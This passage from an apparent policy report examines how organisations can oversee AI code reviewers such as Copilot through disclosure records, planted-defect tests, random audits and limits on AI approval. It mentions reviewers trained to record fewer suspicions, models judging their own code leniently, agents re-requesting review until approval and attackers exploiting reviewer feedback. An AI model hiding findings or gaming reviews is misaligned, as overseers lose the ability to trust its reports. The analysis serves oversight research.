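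That proof has to cover how many tests the reviewer ran and how each one ended. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a trader who can hide poor returns by presenting a shorter record, because nobody else knows how long the trial period lasted. Similarly, a reviewer could run twelve tests and present only the nine that passed. The maintainer would notice the missing three only if she knew the total. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a product test that is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and the buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. A reviewer could hide a failed test in the same way if its record left out tests that timed out.

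### Why voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough

Unravelling also depends on the overseer being sceptical of silence. Suppose the reviewer has evidence 90% of the time, but the maintainer assumes that any change the reviewer says nothing about is of average value, 0.5. The reviewer can then hide everything below 0.5, and the changes it says nothing about are worth only about 0.30 on average. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee, which would make them even less sceptical than this maintainer.

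A sceptical overseer may still learn nothing, because automated reviewers often withhold findings for reasons unrelated to her reaction. For example, a fixed vote threshold would suppress the same findings even if she rejected every change with a clean review. The company that sells the reviewer might show customers more, but only if enough of them demanded it and could check the result.

Disclosure costs can also prevent full disclosure. In the example above, if the reviewer has evidence 90% of the time and loses 0.1 whenever it presents that evidence, it stays silent below 0.35 instead of 0.24. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can still occur with a positive cost, because when very bad outcomes are common, silence can look so damning that the sender discloses anyway. They also find many negative surprises among companies' earnings forecasts, which standard models would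 rule out. They explain this by a disclosure cost that varies from case to case and that outsiders cannot observe.

Good reviewers may hesitate to publish their records too. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, show that good news can make its sender look bad, because the weakest senders who have such news gain most from announcing it. The paper tests the theory on academics' use of titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings. A mandate can help good senders, because disclosure no longer suggests that they are eager to impress. This effect is probably small for software, where customers have good reasons to want a record of the tests.

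A penalty for withholding changes the reviewer's calculation more directly. In Bertomeu and colleagues' framework, such a penalty can be treated as a negative cost of disclosure. If the reviewer has evidence half the time, an expected penalty of 0.1 lowers its threshold from 0.41 to about 0.32, and an expected penalty of 0.5 leads it to disclose everything. The expected penalty is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the organisation detected only one concealment in ten, full disclosure would require an actual penalty of 5, which is five times the difference between the best change and the worst.

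Developers can change what an automated reviewer reports, even though it doesn't fear penalties as a manager does. The simplest approach for an organisation that configures its own reviewer is to require a record of every review.

### A rule in five parts

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposes a similar record for public bodies that rely on AI-produced evidence. This short "assurance record" would list the intended use, the model version and settings, the cases the evaluators left out, the properties nobody tested, and the rule for sending outputs to human review. Yorke has not tested whether such records improve scrutiny.

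The assurance record describes how an organisation evaluated a system. The maintainer also needs to know what happened in each review, including what the reviewer withheld. A rule based on the gaps in her information could require the following:

1. A coverage statement that gives the reviewer's version and settings, the files it opened and skipped, the outside systems it consulted, and every test it ran with the result.
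2. Every finding, with its severity and the estimated probability that it is real, as well as the probability that the whole change contains a serious defect.
3. A list of the findings that the reviewer or a later filter withheld, with the reason for each.
4. What happened to each finding, who decided this, and what evidence they had.
5. Delivery of the record to the overseer before she decides, with an update whenever the author changes the code.

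The coverage statement could help with the clinics' third defect. The reviewer might state there that it had checked all the code in the repository that reads the appointment table, but no outside programs. That would give a maintainer who knows about the laboratory's system a reason to think of it.

The version and settings matter because similar systems can give different results on the same case. Yorke used eight configurations of one older model, GPT-4o, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different configurations. Similarly, a code reviewer could stop reporting a particular defect after an update even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

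Estimated probabilities need similar care. Yorke also tested a rule that flagged any output with a score below 0.99 for human review, and it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. This may be partly because the scores were sometimes taken before the model had given its final answer. Still, an overseer should not assume that an estimate of 20% means the same thing from two reviewers unless somebody has checked the estimates against known defects.

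The rule requires a probability for the whole change because ten doubtful findings can add up to a serious risk, and because a model sometimes detects a flaw that it cannot describe. The individual findings are still necessary, because the maintainer could not work out what to fix from a single probability.

Knowing why a finding was withheld would show the maintainer which filter to question. The reviewer might have dropped it because another model disproved it using a file from the repository, or because the reviewer's instructions exclude problems with unlikely causes. The maintainer could accept the disproof but disagree that running the conversion script twice is unlikely. Much of this information already exists. For example, GitHub's Lite reviewer counts the votes for each finding, so its software could store the count with little extra work.

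A record of withheld findings would also make it harder to overrate a reviewer that reports only what several models agree on. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. On 191 questions, all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human one. The human coders could have been wrong on some of these, but agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence of that.

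### What GitHub already records

GitHub has introduced features that are close to some parts of this rule. According to GitHub, every Copilot review since September 2026 has included an approval assessment in its overview comment, which shows whether the change is ready to approve in Copilot's assessment. This does not count as an approval.

An assessment could convey a doubt that Copilot left out of its comments, but it is much less informative than a probability. Once the clinics' agent had fixed both reported problems, Copilot might consider the change ready even though the withheld findings together posed a considerable risk. The announcement does not explain how Copilot weighs withheld findings. A favourable assessment might even lead the maintainer to read less.

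In August 2026, GitHub also began asking people why they were closing a Copilot comment. According to GitHub, they can choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". These options cover part of what the rule would require about resolutions, but GitHub presents them as feedback for its own product team. An overseer would also need to know who chose the reason and how that person checked it.

Disclosure is more important now that AI agents also respond to reviews. In September 2026 GitHub (2026) released a preview of Agent Merge, which prepares a pull request for merging by resolving the feedback on it. Suppose the clinics' coding agent stops the calendar export from crashing by leaving out every appointment without an end time, and then marks the review comment as addressed. The maintainer would have more reason to check the fix if the record showed that the agent had closed the comment itself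 and added no test.

In the experiments GitHub describes in its announcement of review levels, which Releasebot reproduces, an AI agent judged whether developers had fixed or ignored each problem, and a comment counted as a false positive if a user had explicitly called it incorrect or invalid. A mistaken "Incorrect" could therefore mislead the reviewer's developers as well as the overseer. Recording who gave the reason, and on what evidence, would let both give more weight to a judgement by someone who knows the code.

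### Full lists, counts and summaries

The organisation still has to decide how to present the record. The maintainer could receive all ten withheld findings, only a count of them, or a short summary. The table compares these options for a case where two of the ten findings are real, using the earlier illustrative figures (a saving of 100 for each defect, and a cost of 10 for each check and 20 for each false alarm).

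| What the maintainer receives | What she does | Defects found | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | Checks all ten findings | Both | −60 |
| Count | Runs the conversion once on a copy of the database, at a cost of 50 | One, if she notices the wrong day in the monthly report | 50 |
| Three highest-ranked findings | Checks those three | None, one or both | −90, 30 or 150 |
| Summary of the main causes | Runs the conversion twice on a copy and checks the report, at a cost of 60 | Both | 140 |

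The count is quick to read and gives her a reason to be careful. But it gives her no particular reason to run the script twice, and a single trial run would not expose the worst defect. A ranked list is useful only if the ranking is good. If the three findings are no more likely to be real than the other seven, checking them loses 18 on average, which is three-tenths of the loss from checking the full list.

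The summary works best here because the overseer can see from it what to test. It might have one line about running the script twice, another about which day the reports use, and a third for everything else. One trial run can then settle several findings. However, a model would probably write the summary and could put the dangerous finding under "everything else", so the overseer should be able to open the full list from the summary.

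In May 2026, GitHub began labelling the comments that Copilot posts as high, medium or low severity and grouping similar ones (GitHub, 2026). If the same poor variable name appears throughout a change, for example, Copilot mentions it only once. The same approach could make withheld findings easier to read, but they should stay separate from the posted comments. Otherwise a developer might change the code because of a finding that the reviewer gave only a 20% chance of being correct.

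### Auditors and the EU AI Act

Auditors have long had a duty to disclose problems to the people who oversee a company. International Standard on Auditing 265 concerns internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. An auditor who finds a significant deficiency in these controls must report it promptly and in writing to those charged with governance, usually the board of directors. The report must describe the deficiency and its possible effects.

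The auditor must also explain that the audit was meant to give an opinion on the financial statements, not on how well the controls work, and that the report covers only deficiencies found during the audit. Like a coverage statement, this warns the board not to treat a short list as proof that everything else is sound. Directors also hear from the auditor, not only from the managers responsible for the controls. But the standard lets the auditor judge which deficiencies are significant, so the board does not receive everything the auditor noticed. A rule for software could be stricter, because an automated reviewer can easily record minor findings.

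The EU's AI Act regulates oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions it gives to organisations using the system. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In Yorke's summary, this includes detecting anomalies, accounting for automation bias, interpreting outputs, overriding the system and intervening. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must also give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

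In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Even then, the Act will not require the disclosures in the five-part rule. An accuracy figure in the instructions describes the system's average performance, not what it withheld in a particular case. Article 12 requires that the system be able to keep logs, but not that the logs list the findings it dropped or that anyone show the logs to the overseer before she decides. An ordinary code reviewer is also unlikely to count as a high-risk system, so the clinics would probably have to adopt a disclosure rule voluntarily or write it into a contract.

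Yorke compared 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they generally call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices to organisations. The documents do not consistently require reports on shared errors, selective evaluation or how outputs reach human reviewers. A UK template allows public bodies to leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. Organisations may need some discretion because suitable tests vary between tasks, but Yorke argues that they should have to justify how they use it.

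### Too much for the overseer to read

A longer record could make the attention gap worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. If the maintainer has ten pull requests that take 15 minutes each, she needs 150 minutes. If each pull request also comes with ten withheld findings that take three minutes apiece, she needs 450 minutes. If she has only 150, she could properly review a third of the work.

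A one-minute summary for each pull request raises the total from 150 minutes to only 160. If a summary leads her to open the full list for one of the ten pull requests, the total becomes 190. She is still 40 minutes short, but she can spend her time on the changes with the most warning signs. A rule can therefore require a full record without requiring her to read all of it.

Naito argues that if the volume of work keeps growing, a one-off improvement only delays overload. At a growth rate of 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Naito recommends limiting how much work enters review. The model is theoretical and applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent applications. The recommendation may be easier to follow inside a company, which can limit how many pull requests its own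 agents open.

Too little time can make reviews worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

Disclosure could also make the overseer easier to blame. If ten findings reached the maintainer three minutes before a deadline, the record would show that she was warned but not that she had no time to act on the warning. Naito mentions Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility without meaningful control. An organisation can reduce this risk by setting a minimum time between delivery and approval, and by letting the overseer postpone a merge without having to prove a defect.

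### Overseers who copy the reviewer's mistakes

A detailed report can also draw the overseer's attention away from problems the reviewer missed. This anchoring effect differs from automation bias because it can happen even if she carefully checks every finding. If all ten withheld findings concern dates and times, the maintainer may never ask who else reads the appointment table.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) examines this problem for academic journals, where an editor usually relies on two human referees. An AI report may help each referee, but if both read it, they may repeat its mistakes and overlook what it missed, so the editor learns less from having two referees. Gans finds that giving the report to only one referee can work better than giving it to both or neither.

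The right policy depends on how similar the AI report makes the reviews. Suppose two engineers review the clinics' conversion, and each has a 30% chance of finding a certain defect without the report and a 50% chance with it. If neither gets the report, the chance that at least one finds the defect is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If only one gets it, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. If both get it and their searches stay independent, the chance is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. But if the report leads both to look in the same places, so that they always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 50%.

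The clinics could give the full record to the maintainer and ask a colleague to review the most sensitive files without it. If the maintainer works alone, she could write down her own concerns before opening the record. Her review may still not be fully independent. Gans points out that even a report that arrives after the reviews can change what people investigate, if they know in advance what it will check. A maintainer who expects a thorough check of the time zones may not check them herself. That could save effort if the automated reviewer is good at finding such defects, but is risky otherwise.

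Withholding the official report does not ensure independence either, because people may consult their own AI tools. Gans finds that sharing the report can help if it replaces private tools that all make similar errors. Journals could test their policy by randomizing who receives the AI report and comparing how often the referees disagree, which does not require knowing the manuscripts' true quality. A software company could do the same and also compare which defects appear later. The evidence so far comes from a model of academic refereeing, so there is little basis for a fixed policy on code review.

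### Confidential sources and authors who attack

Some records contain information that the overseer is not allowed to read. The clinics' incident tracker, for instance, might include patients' details. The reviewer could still disclose that one finding relies on an incident report, give the report's number and name a colleague who has access. The maintainer could ask that colleague to confirm the finding. The maintainer would also know that there was a source she had not seen, which she could not have learned from a clean review.

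In a public software project, anyone may be able to read the pull request page, so a list of suspected security flaws posted there could help an attacker before anybody has fixed them. The project could send such findings to its maintainers privately and publish them after the flaws are fixed.

Even if a project keeps the list private, it has reason to be careful about what it sends to the code's author. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can use a reviewer's feedback to win approval for code that is still vulnerable. Findings disclosed to the overseer should therefore not automatically go to the author.

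Authors still need enough detail to repair ordinary defects. The maintainer could receive the full record and decide which findings to pass on. She might share everything with a trusted colleague, but ask an unknown contributor for a general security test without revealing the reviewer's specific suspicions. This makes more work for her, so a project might reserve it for changes to sensitive code.

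### Reviewers that learn to record less

A disclosure rule could also reduce what the reviewer writes down. If a company judges its reviewer by how many withheld findings later turn out to be real, it could improve that score either by reporting more of the real defects or by changing the reviewer so that it never records doubtful findings. In the second case, the clinics' reviewer would list two findings instead of twelve. It could accurately state that it had withheld nothing, but the maintainer would know no more than before.

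Training could have this effect without anyone intending it. If developers complain about long records, and the company rewards versions of the reviewer that produce fewer complaints, it may select a model that mentions fewer suspicions. The overseer would face Dye's problem again, because she could not tell whether a record was short because the change was sound or because the reviewer had learned to leave things out.

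Part of the answer is to have ordinary software create as much of the record as possible. It can log which files the model opened, which commands it ran and how many runs supported each finding. The model then cannot shorten these parts of the record by leaving things out of its own account. If a reviewer avoided testing the conversion script, the record would show no such test, and the maintainer could ask for one.

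The company can also change what it rewards. When a finding turns out to be real, the company could give the reviewer full credit if it posted the finding, partial credit if it only listed it in the record, and no credit if it left it out. It should not lower the reviewer's score for listing a doubtful finding that it did not post, because the maintainer can ignore the full list when the summary gives her no reason to open it. The credit needs a limit, however, or the reviewer could earn it by filling the list with hundreds of guesses, a few of which might be right.

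Neither measure reveals a suspicion that affected the model's judgement but never appeared in its output. To estimate how often that happens, the organisation would have to give the reviewer changes with known defects and check whether those defects are mentioned anywhere in its record.

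## Checking the reviewer and limiting what it may approve

Even a complete record of the reviewer's findings leaves out the defects the reviewer missed. The maintainer cannot tell from the record how many there are, so somebody has to test the reviewer to find out how reliable a clean review is.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect, and the reviewer wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. At 50% recall, it gives a clean review to 50 defective changes and 810 sound ones, so 50 of the 860 changes with clean reviews, or 5.8%, are defective. At 90% recall, the figure falls to 10 of 820, or 1.2%.

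The risk also depends on how likely a defect was before the review. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 10%.

| Chance of a defect before the review | After a clean review, 50% recall | 75% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 19.2% | 10.6% | 4.5% |

A conversion that touches 40 files probably belongs in the bottom row. Even if a very good reviewer found no problems in it, it would still carry nearly four times the risk of an average change that passed the same review.

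### Planting defects

An organisation can estimate a reviewer's recall by planting defects, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. It can add the defects to copies of real changes and send the copies to the reviewer as ordinary pull requests. It should include some sound changes to measure false alarms, and delete all the copies afterwards.

If the reviewer reports 30 of 40 planted defects, its estimated recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. For an average change, the risk after a clean review could then be from 1.7% to 4.7%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted defects. Even a reviewer that reports all 40 might miss about 7% of such defects.

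The record of withheld findings makes this test more useful. If the record lists six of the ten unreported defects, a filter withheld those six, and the organisation can relax it. The reviewer either missed the other four or failed to record them, so a looser filter would not help with those.

Someone also has to decide whether each comment describes the planted defect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on scientific papers with injected errors, uses a panel of three AI judges for this and checks whether they favour reviewers built on models from their own family. When the panel split, the same-family judge disagreed with the other two about a quarter of the time. Chance alone would give a third, so that judge did not dissent unusually often.

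A harder problem is that planted defects may not resemble real ones. One easy way to plant a defect is to reverse an old bug fix. Suppose the clinics later fix the conversion script by adding a check that stops it from running twice. Reversing that fix produces a short change that deletes the check, and a reviewer would probably notice the deletion. In the original pull request, the check never existed, and the reviewer had to realise that it was missing from a change to 40 files. Recall could therefore be much higher on reversed fixes than on real defects.

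### Tests on known vulnerabilities

Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested an early preview of Copilot's reviewer on seven sets of code with known security flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style, and identified no critical vulnerabilities. It reviewed 878 files of one network analysis program without commenting. On another project, it made no comments at first and seven when asked again.

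These results come from an earlier version of the reviewer, which GitHub has since redesigned. Some of the test pull requests also contained a whole project of about 1,000 files, unlike a normal change.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, using 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They traced each flaw from its fix back to the change that caused it. In most cases they confirmed the match by running an attack that failed before the change, worked after it, and failed again after the fix.

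Eight models reviewed these changes with access to the whole repository but not to its history or the web. A model got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the flaw. The table shows some of the results, including one for Codex Security, OpenAI's security review tool.

| Reviewer | Recall | First finding was correct | No findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 2% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 5% |
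| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex Security | 47.5% | 38–42% | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 20% |

The best models rarely gave a vulnerable change a clean review. When they missed a flaw, they usually reported a different problem. In 68% of all misses, the model commented on a file containing the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program might already have freed. All eight models commented on the file, but four described a memory leak instead. A maintainer who fixed the supposed leak might believe she had dealt with the problem.

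An organisation that counts any comment on the right file as a success will therefore overrate its reviewer. The models also commented on those files in about three-quarters of the versions where the flaw had been repaired, so a comment there is weak evidence that the flaw exists.

The results for GPT-5.6 sol show how much the surrounding software matters. Codex Security used the same model at the same effort setting, but its recall was 8.3 percentage points lower, mostly because it more often reported nothing. An organisation should therefore test the product it uses, with the settings it uses.

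The study covers only flaws that somebody later found and disclosed, in three programming languages. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, including its own, although using a different judge changed only seven of the verdicts on its reviews. Yang and colleagues did not test Copilot's reviewer, so their figures don't measure how much it has improved since 2025.

### Re-examining a random sample

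Planted defects test only for problems that somebody thought to plant. To find others, the organisation can randomly pick changes that had clean reviews and have a person examine them thoroughly. That person needs access to the incident tracker and the agent's working log, and enough time to ask other teams what depends on the code. In the clinics' conversion, they might discover the laboratory's system, which no test of the reviewer inside the repository would reveal.

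The sample also gives an estimate of recall on real defects. Suppose the reviewer has correctly flagged 50 defective changes and given 860 others a clean review. The examiner checks 50 of the 860 and finds defects in three, or 6%. That implies about 52 defective changes among the 860, so the reviewer caught roughly half of all the defective changes. Because this estimate rests on only three defects, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%.

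This method requires more examinations as defects become rarer. Bodkin and colleagues calculate sample sizes for a different kind of audit, but the same arithmetic applies here. If 5% of cleared changes are defective, examining 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one defective change. If 1% are defective, the same chance requires examining about 230. These figures assume that the examiner never misses a defect, which is optimistic.

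Choosing the sample at random matters because people otherwise tend to recheck changes that look suspicious. Those checks may find more defects per hour, but they cannot show how many defects remain in the changes that look fine.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second automated reviewer is cheaper than a person, but it helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. If the four best models in Yang and colleagues' study had made independent mistakes, all four would have missed the same flaw in about one of the 265 cases. They did so in 24 cases, and adding the other four models reduced that number only to 23.

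Some flaws seem to be hard for every model. Average recall fell from about 70% when the cause lay in one file to under 40% when it was spread across five or more. A different set-up for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported more findings, caught six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings, so the maintainer would have had much more to check.

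A second review by the same model can produce findings that the first did not. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of two such reviews overlapped by 52.2%. It also cites research on more than 350 language models in which larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. A second reviewer from another company may therefore be less independent than the overseer expects.

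The organisation can check this by giving the proposed second reviewer the planted defects that the first one missed. If the first reviewer missed ten of 40, a second reviewer that also has 75% recall might catch seven or eight of those ten, or none, depending on how much the two tend to miss the same defects.

A reviewer might also be lenient towards work by its own model, much as Tirole's supervisor sides with the agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge the same action more favourably when the conversation implies that they took it, especially when the code is incorrect. *Style, Not Self* (2026) points to coding style as a cause. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions over DeepSeek's more often than other judges did, but there was no significant preference once the researchers had given all the code the same style. These results suggest starting the review in a fresh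 conversation that does not present the code as the reviewer's own.

Self-review is already common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them. In 208,145 cases (84%), at least one review came from the same product that had written the code. Copilot reviewing its own work accounts for 80% of these, so the figure reflects how GitHub sets up Copilot more than it reflects the market as a whole.

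The data show no obvious leniency by reviewers toward their own product's pull requests. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q averaged 58% to 65% more comments on these than on others, and Codex made about the same number on both. But a few pull requests with very many comments explain most of the difference, and the pull requests in the two groups may differ in size and difficulty. A lenient reviewer could also make many trivial comments and still overlook a serious defect.

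The study cannot measure shared blind spots either, because nobody knows which of these pull requests contained defects. Two products may also use the same underlying model, and one product may use several. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an unrelated one.

### Comprehension audits

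These methods test the automated reviewer. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed also testing people, through what they call comprehension audits, at companies that develop the most advanced AI systems and increasingly use AI to do the research. They reason that approval means little if nobody responsible for the work understands it.

Independent auditors first learn how the company works, and then monitor its projects. They select a piece of work at random or because of warning signs, such as a team producing much more code with fewer review comments. The auditors study the work before telling the team, and then schedule a meeting with the team soon enough that its members don't have time to learn what they should already know.

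At the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the people responsible for the work explain it without AI help. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit can lose its right to release anything after repeated failures. Teams can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for gaps in their knowledge.

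In one of the paper's invented examples, a team builds software that runs AI training experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team lead explains the design well and says the ranking excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, the team discovers that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although somebody had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

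The maintainer of the booking software would probably fail a similar audit if asked what happens when the conversion script runs twice. Even a pass would not prove the script correct, because the audit tests understanding, and people can understand a design that contains a mistake.

To show that human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026.

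| Measure | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code submitted by the median regular contributor | 100 | 283 |
| Human comments per line, changes with no detected AI use | 100 | 46 |
| Human comments per line, changes with detected AI use | No AI use detected | 36 |
| Human review of changes with no detected AI use | About 80% | About 80% |
| Human review of changes from accounts with very high output | About 50% | Below 30% |

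The first three rows set the early-2024 level at 100, and both comment rates use the same starting point. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the amount of code grew 2.83 times, comments per line would have fallen to 35. Both rates fell close to that level, which suggests that people kept commenting at about their old pace while the amount of code grew. He and colleagues found much the same at a single company.

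Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and the comparison between AI-written and other changes is uncertain. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written changes overall, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors. AI tools often leave no trace in the public record, so the group with no detected AI use probably contains some AI-written code.

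No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the true failure rate were 10%. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, which is far too much for routine pull requests. If the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Few organisations have the expertise to conduct such audits, and those that do would need the companies' cooperation.

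### Letting the reviewer approve changes

An organisation can also limit the harm from a reviewer's mistakes by restricting what the reviewer may decide. Cloudflare lets its system approve changes under set rules, and humans can override it. In September 2026, GitHub released a preview that lets Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires.

The feature is off by default. Administrators can allow or block it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The clinics could let Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to anything that touches the appointment table. For sensitive files, they could also require approvals from a named team before a merge, using the rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026).

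A file's location is only a rough guide to risk. Changing one word in a settings file can stop a service, while rewriting a test may be harmless. The clinics should also keep Copilot from approving changes to its own review instructions, since the coding agent can edit them.

Copilot's approval lapses when somebody adds new commits, as a person's does, and the author can then ask for a fresh review. This stops an agent from getting approval for a harmless change and then adding a dangerous one. But an agent could keep making small edits and asking Copilot for another review until it approves. If Copilot has a 25% chance of missing a defect in each review, and the reviews are independent, it has a 58% chance of missing it at least once in three reviews. A team could prevent this by requiring a person to decide once Copilot has declined to approve.

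The best argument for letting Copilot approve some changes is that people have too little time to read everything. A maintainer with 600 minutes for 100 pull requests has six minutes for each. If Copilot handles the 70 least risky ones, she has 20 minutes for each of the other 30. The record is also more accurate when it lists Copilot as the approver than when it lists a person who may not have read the change.

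One reason to keep human approval is that the automated reviewer lacks some relevant knowledge, such as how the laboratory uses the appointment table. Another is that somebody has to take responsibility for the code afterwards. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Most did not reject such work outright, but they wanted a limited scope, evidence beyond automated tests and an identifiable person who would own the code after the merge. The survey records what people say they want, and it covered AI authors, not AI approvers. A team could also name an owner for code that Copilot approves, so the need for a responsible person is not enough on its own to justify requiring human approval.

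The value of a human review also depends on how many defects the maintainer would catch by reading. Suppose a careful reading costs $30 of her time and finds 30% of the defects that remain after a clean review. If the risk of a remaining defect is 5.8%, reading is worth the money when a defect would cost more than about $1,700 (30 ÷ 0.058 ÷ 0.3). If the risk is 1.2%, the threshold is about $8,200. The clinics should therefore keep a careful human review for the conversion, which could send patients to appointments at the wrong time, but they could do without one for a help page. If she approves without reading, requiring her approval adds a delay without reducing the risk.

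These figures depend on Copilot's recall, which can change when GitHub updates the underlying model. New commits cancel an existing approval, but GitHub's announcement does not describe a similar safeguard for model updates. The clinics would have to repeat their tests after each update and stop letting Copilot approve changes to any files where its recall had fallen too far.
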